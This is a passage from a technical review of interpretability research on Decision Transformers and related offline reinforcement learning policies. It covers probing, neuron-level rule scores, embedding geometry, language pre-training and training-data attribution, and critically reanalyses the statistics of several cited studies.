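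Probes can also suggest why a return token might become redundant. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on recordings of agents pursuing unlabelled subgoals in a gridworld. Linear probes identified the current subgoal with about 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 per cent from the middle layers onwards. The model had apparently learned to infer an agent's subgoal from its behaviour. A Decision Transformer that could likewise infer whether an agent was an expert or a novice would need the return token less.

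*From Memories to Maps* includes a successful probe that suggested the wrong mechanism. The paper's three-layer transformer acts on a record of past moves and rewards instead of a target return. In a 5-by-5 grid, a linear probe accurately read the value of the agent's current position, which normally means the future reward expected from it. This might mistakenly suggest that the model chooses actions by comparing values, as many reinforcement learning methods do.

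However, the probe was more accurate when the researchers defined value by the straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of moves. A goal four squares to the right and a goal two squares right and two squares up are both four moves away, so they should give the same value, but their straight-line distances are 4 and about 2.8. The researchers concluded that the model represents the geometry of the grid and that the apparent value comes from it. In branching mazes, the probe could read value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too close to guide an agent through the whole maze.

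They then tested the mechanism by blocking attention to selected memories. The model could still choose correctly without reading the states between its position and the goal, which is evidence against step-by-step planning at the moment of decision. In the grid, blocking memories near the agent or the goal impaired the model's choices, but only in the second layer. Together with probes for position and direction, this supports the view that the model works out the direction to the goal and moves that way. Researchers could study a Decision Transformer in a similar sequence by probing for the return, checking what else could explain the result, and then intervening.

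### Do single neurons follow single rules?

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, studied whether each neuron in a policy specialises in one kind of situation. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the robot's state. Every path through the tree gives a rule, such as "the back shin is rotating at −0.945 or less and the front tip is rising at 0.109 or less". They calculated three scores from these rules:

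- **Response variance** measures how much a neuron's activation varies between steps that follow the same rule. A lower score is better.
- **Mutual information gap** compares how much the most informative neuron and the runner-up reveal about each rule. A large gap means that one neuron stands out.
- **Modularity** is highest when each neuron is informative about only one rule.

Most of the experiments used small networks, but the researchers also tested one trained Decision Transformer that scored about 10,000 in HalfCheetah. They analysed the 128 numbers from which it predicts its action.

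| Network | Response variance | Mutual information gap | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.981 |
| Best of six small networks | 0.011 | 0.216 | 0.979 |
| Worst of six small networks | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.960 |

The Decision Transformer had the best variance and modularity, but its mutual information gap was below the small networks' average of 0.179. The comparison is rough, because the small networks learned by trial and error, earned much less reward and mostly had ten neurons to interpret. The number of rules alone can also affect modularity. Suppose a neuron is most informative about one rule, half as informative about two others and uninformative about the rest. With 11 rules, its modularity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) / 10 = 0.95. With 101 rules, it is 0.995, although the neuron is no more specialised.

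The trees receive only the robot's state, so the scores do not test whether any neuron represents the return. A neuron that responded to the return could appear to follow a rule about speed, just as a probe can confuse the two. Adding the return-to-go to each tree's inputs and running the policy at several targets would help separate return from speed.

A neuron that follows a simple rule isn't necessarily important either. Wang and colleagues removed eight neurons, one at a time, from a small network that steers a car. Two of the neurons mainly tracked the car's speed, and a third followed no clear rule. The car still covered at least 97 per cent of its route without any one of these three, but 29 per cent or less without any one of the other five. The researchers did not repeat the test on the Decision Transformer.

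In a principal component analysis, ten directions accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in the Decision Transformer's 128 numbers, so those numbers are far from independent. The analysis does not show what the directions represent.

### The geometry of state embeddings

In *Toward Explainable Offline RL*, Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025) tried to explain differences in performance by the overall arrangement of state embeddings. They studied the Elastic Decision Transformer, which adjusts the length of its history as it acts. Shortening the history can help it join good parts of different trajectories, which the ordinary Decision Transformer does poorly.

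They compared this model with two variants that add a loss called intrinsic motivation. A frozen network with random weights turns a vector into a set of numbers, and the loss is a second network's error in predicting them. In exploration, a large error marks an unfamiliar state worth visiting. Here the data are fixed, so the error only affects how the model learns its representations. EDT-SIL applies the loss to the state embeddings, and EDT-TIL applies it to the transformer's outputs.

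Guiducci and colleagues measured three properties of the state embeddings. The covariance trace adds up the variance of every coordinate, the L2 norm is the average length of the vectors, and the cosine similarity is averaged over pairs of vectors. The first two overlap heavily, because

covariance trace = average squared length − squared length of the average vector.

When the average vector is short, the trace nearly equals the square of the vectors' average length. For the unmodified model on the Ant task, the two values are 620.8 and 621.0.

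The study associates EDT-SIL with more compact embeddings and EDT-TIL with more nearly perpendicular ones. The measurements support the EDT-SIL claim well, since the trace fell in seven of eight combinations of robot and dataset. The trace may have fallen because the frozen network is a linear layer with no initial offset, so smaller embeddings give smaller outputs, which probably makes the prediction error easier to reduce. The evidence for EDT-TIL is weaker, because its average cosine similarity fell in only four of the eight cases.

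Vectors can also have a low average cosine similarity without being perpendicular. If 500 embeddings point one way and 500 point the opposite way, the average over all pairs is about −0.001, yet every vector lies on the same line. MemoryDT's embeddings for keys and balls were partly arranged this way.

The study's main claim is that these properties correlate strongly with performance. For each robot, it reports the correlation for the most predictive property on the medium dataset. It omits the sample sizes, but three pairs of averages, one per model, are enough to reproduce all four values. The table adds two calculations from the published data: how often three unrelated, normally distributed points would give a correlation at least as strong, and the same correlation on the medium-replay dataset.

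| Robot | Property | Correlation, medium (n = 3) | Probability by chance | Correlation, medium-replay (n = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Covariance trace | −0.907 | 28% | +0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | Covariance trace | +0.850 | 35% | +0.25 |
| Hopper | Cosine similarity | +0.658 | 54% | +0.97 |
| Walker2d | Cosine similarity | −0.950 | 20% | −0.93 |

Even the strongest correlation on the medium dataset would arise by chance about one time in five, and choosing the best of three properties makes a chance result even more likely. The correlation for Ant changes sign on the second dataset, while those for Hopper and Walker2d persist. For HalfCheetah, the three models' scores on the medium dataset range only from 42.18 to 42.46, so there is hardly any difference in performance to explain.

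The study also reports significance tests for the differences in geometry, some with p-values below 0.001. The p-values match a test on three models with three measurements each. For the measurements, Guiducci and colleagues ran the best trained model for a single episode and repeated this three times. The tests therefore show that these particular trained networks differ, but not that the extra loss caused the difference, since two networks trained in the same way might differ as much.

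Each model also chose its own actions during these episodes, so the models visited different states. Those states, rather than the embedding layers, could explain part of the difference in geometry. Passing the same recorded states through every model would remove this problem, and training each variant several times would provide a proper sample.

### What language pre-training contributes

Embeddings and weights can also carry over from a different task. In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) compared Decision Transformers that started from random weights, from the language model GPT-2 and from the image model iGPT. Takagi trained all three on robot recordings and tested them with the usual window of 20 steps. Takagi also trained the random-weight and GPT-2 versions with a window of one step.

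| Medium dataset | Language, 20 steps | Random, 20 steps | Images, 20 steps | Language, 1 step | Random, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 67.7 | 2.6 | 83.7 | −0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 48.6 | 1.3 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| Walker2d | 71.2 | 71.0 | 4.3 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

Language pre-training improved the final score only on Hopper, although it also sped up learning with a one-step context window. Image pre-training made performance much worse. Takagi traced part of this failure to unusually large gradients in iGPT's first normalisation layer. Because training caps the size of each update, these few parameters accounted for most of the change allowed at each step.

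To find out what the language model contributed, Takagi compared each network's activations before and after training on robot data. The pre-trained models' activations changed a great deal, but most of their weights changed little. Takagi then estimated the mutual information between the activations and the data. The randomly initialised model's activations contained more information about both the inputs and the actions than GPT-2's did, but GPT-2 scored higher on Hopper, so the amount of information in a network's activations is a poor guide to how well it acts.

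By these estimates, GPT-2's activations at return tokens consistently had more information about the recorded action than its activations at other tokens. This does not show that the return itself was more informative, because after the first attention layer, a return token's vector can also contain information about all the earlier states and actions, which help predict what the agent does next.

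Takagi suggests that GPT-2 contributes "context-like information", a general way of relating tokens that it learned from text. Two further experiments on Hopper with a one-step window support the idea that GPT-2 retains something useful from that training. Replacing any single block of the random model, except block 1, with one from GPT-2 sped up learning. GPT-2's blocks, again except block 1, also mostly kept their original attention distance, which is the typical distance to the tokens they attend to.

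A simpler explanation, that GPT-2's starting weights were better scaled, also fits the results. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the random model did as well with one step as with 20, so older steps were not essential there. Its collapse on Hopper may have been a training failure that GPT-2 avoided because of its better-scaled weights. Shuffling the numbers within each GPT-2 weight matrix would help to test this, because it preserves their scale but destroys what the model learned from text. Takagi used only one random seed for the analysis, so the Hopper result could also be partly luck.

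### Tracing an action back to the recordings

Training-data attribution looks for the recordings that made a policy choose a particular action. Deshmukh and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023. A reproducibility study of their work, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), tested it on a gridworld, three Atari games and HalfCheetah. The method has four main steps:

1. A sequence model turns each trajectory into a vector, and an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters.
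2. The researchers train a policy on all the data and another policy on the data without each cluster.
3. They give every policy the same state and compare the actions.
4. They attribute the original action to a cluster whose removal changes the action but alters the dataset as a whole as little as possible.

Unlike a probe, attribution by retraining is an intervention: it removes data and observes the result. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and *TREX* (2026) notes that this kind of attribution uses smaller policies, so the explanation may not apply to the original policy. A different random seed can also change an action, so researchers need to retrain several times on the full dataset, with different seeds, to find out how often that happens.

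Removing one cluster of training trajectories at a time can miss a cause when the data are redundant. Suppose a state appears in two clusters of 60 trajectories each that move forward and one cluster of 40 that turn right. Removing either forward cluster leaves "forward" as the most common action, so neither appears responsible, but removing both would make "right" the most common. Ablating a model component can miss its role in the same way if a backup component takes over.

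The policies in the reproducibility study were not Decision Transformers. For a return-conditioned policy, which trajectories affect an action should depend on the target return. Suppose the 160 trajectories in the example all have a return of 10, and a fourth cluster, recorded from novices, has a return of 0. Removing the novices' trajectories should not change a perfectly trained network's action at a target of 10, although they determine its action at a target of 0. If removing them changed a real network's action at a target of 10, this would be evidence that the network's response to high returns also depends on poor recordings. Chen and colleagues' Atari results make that plausible, since the Decision Transformer far outperformed an imitator trained only on the best episodes.

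*Know your Trajectory* (2025) objects that the clusters may be hard to explain. A cluster does not come with a description such as "cautious walkers". Whole trajectories can also be too coarse, because a long recording may contain several behaviours. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and attribute actions to shorter segments instead. With a Decision Transformer, the segments would have to keep their original return labels, because a label also depends on rewards the agent earned after the segment ended.
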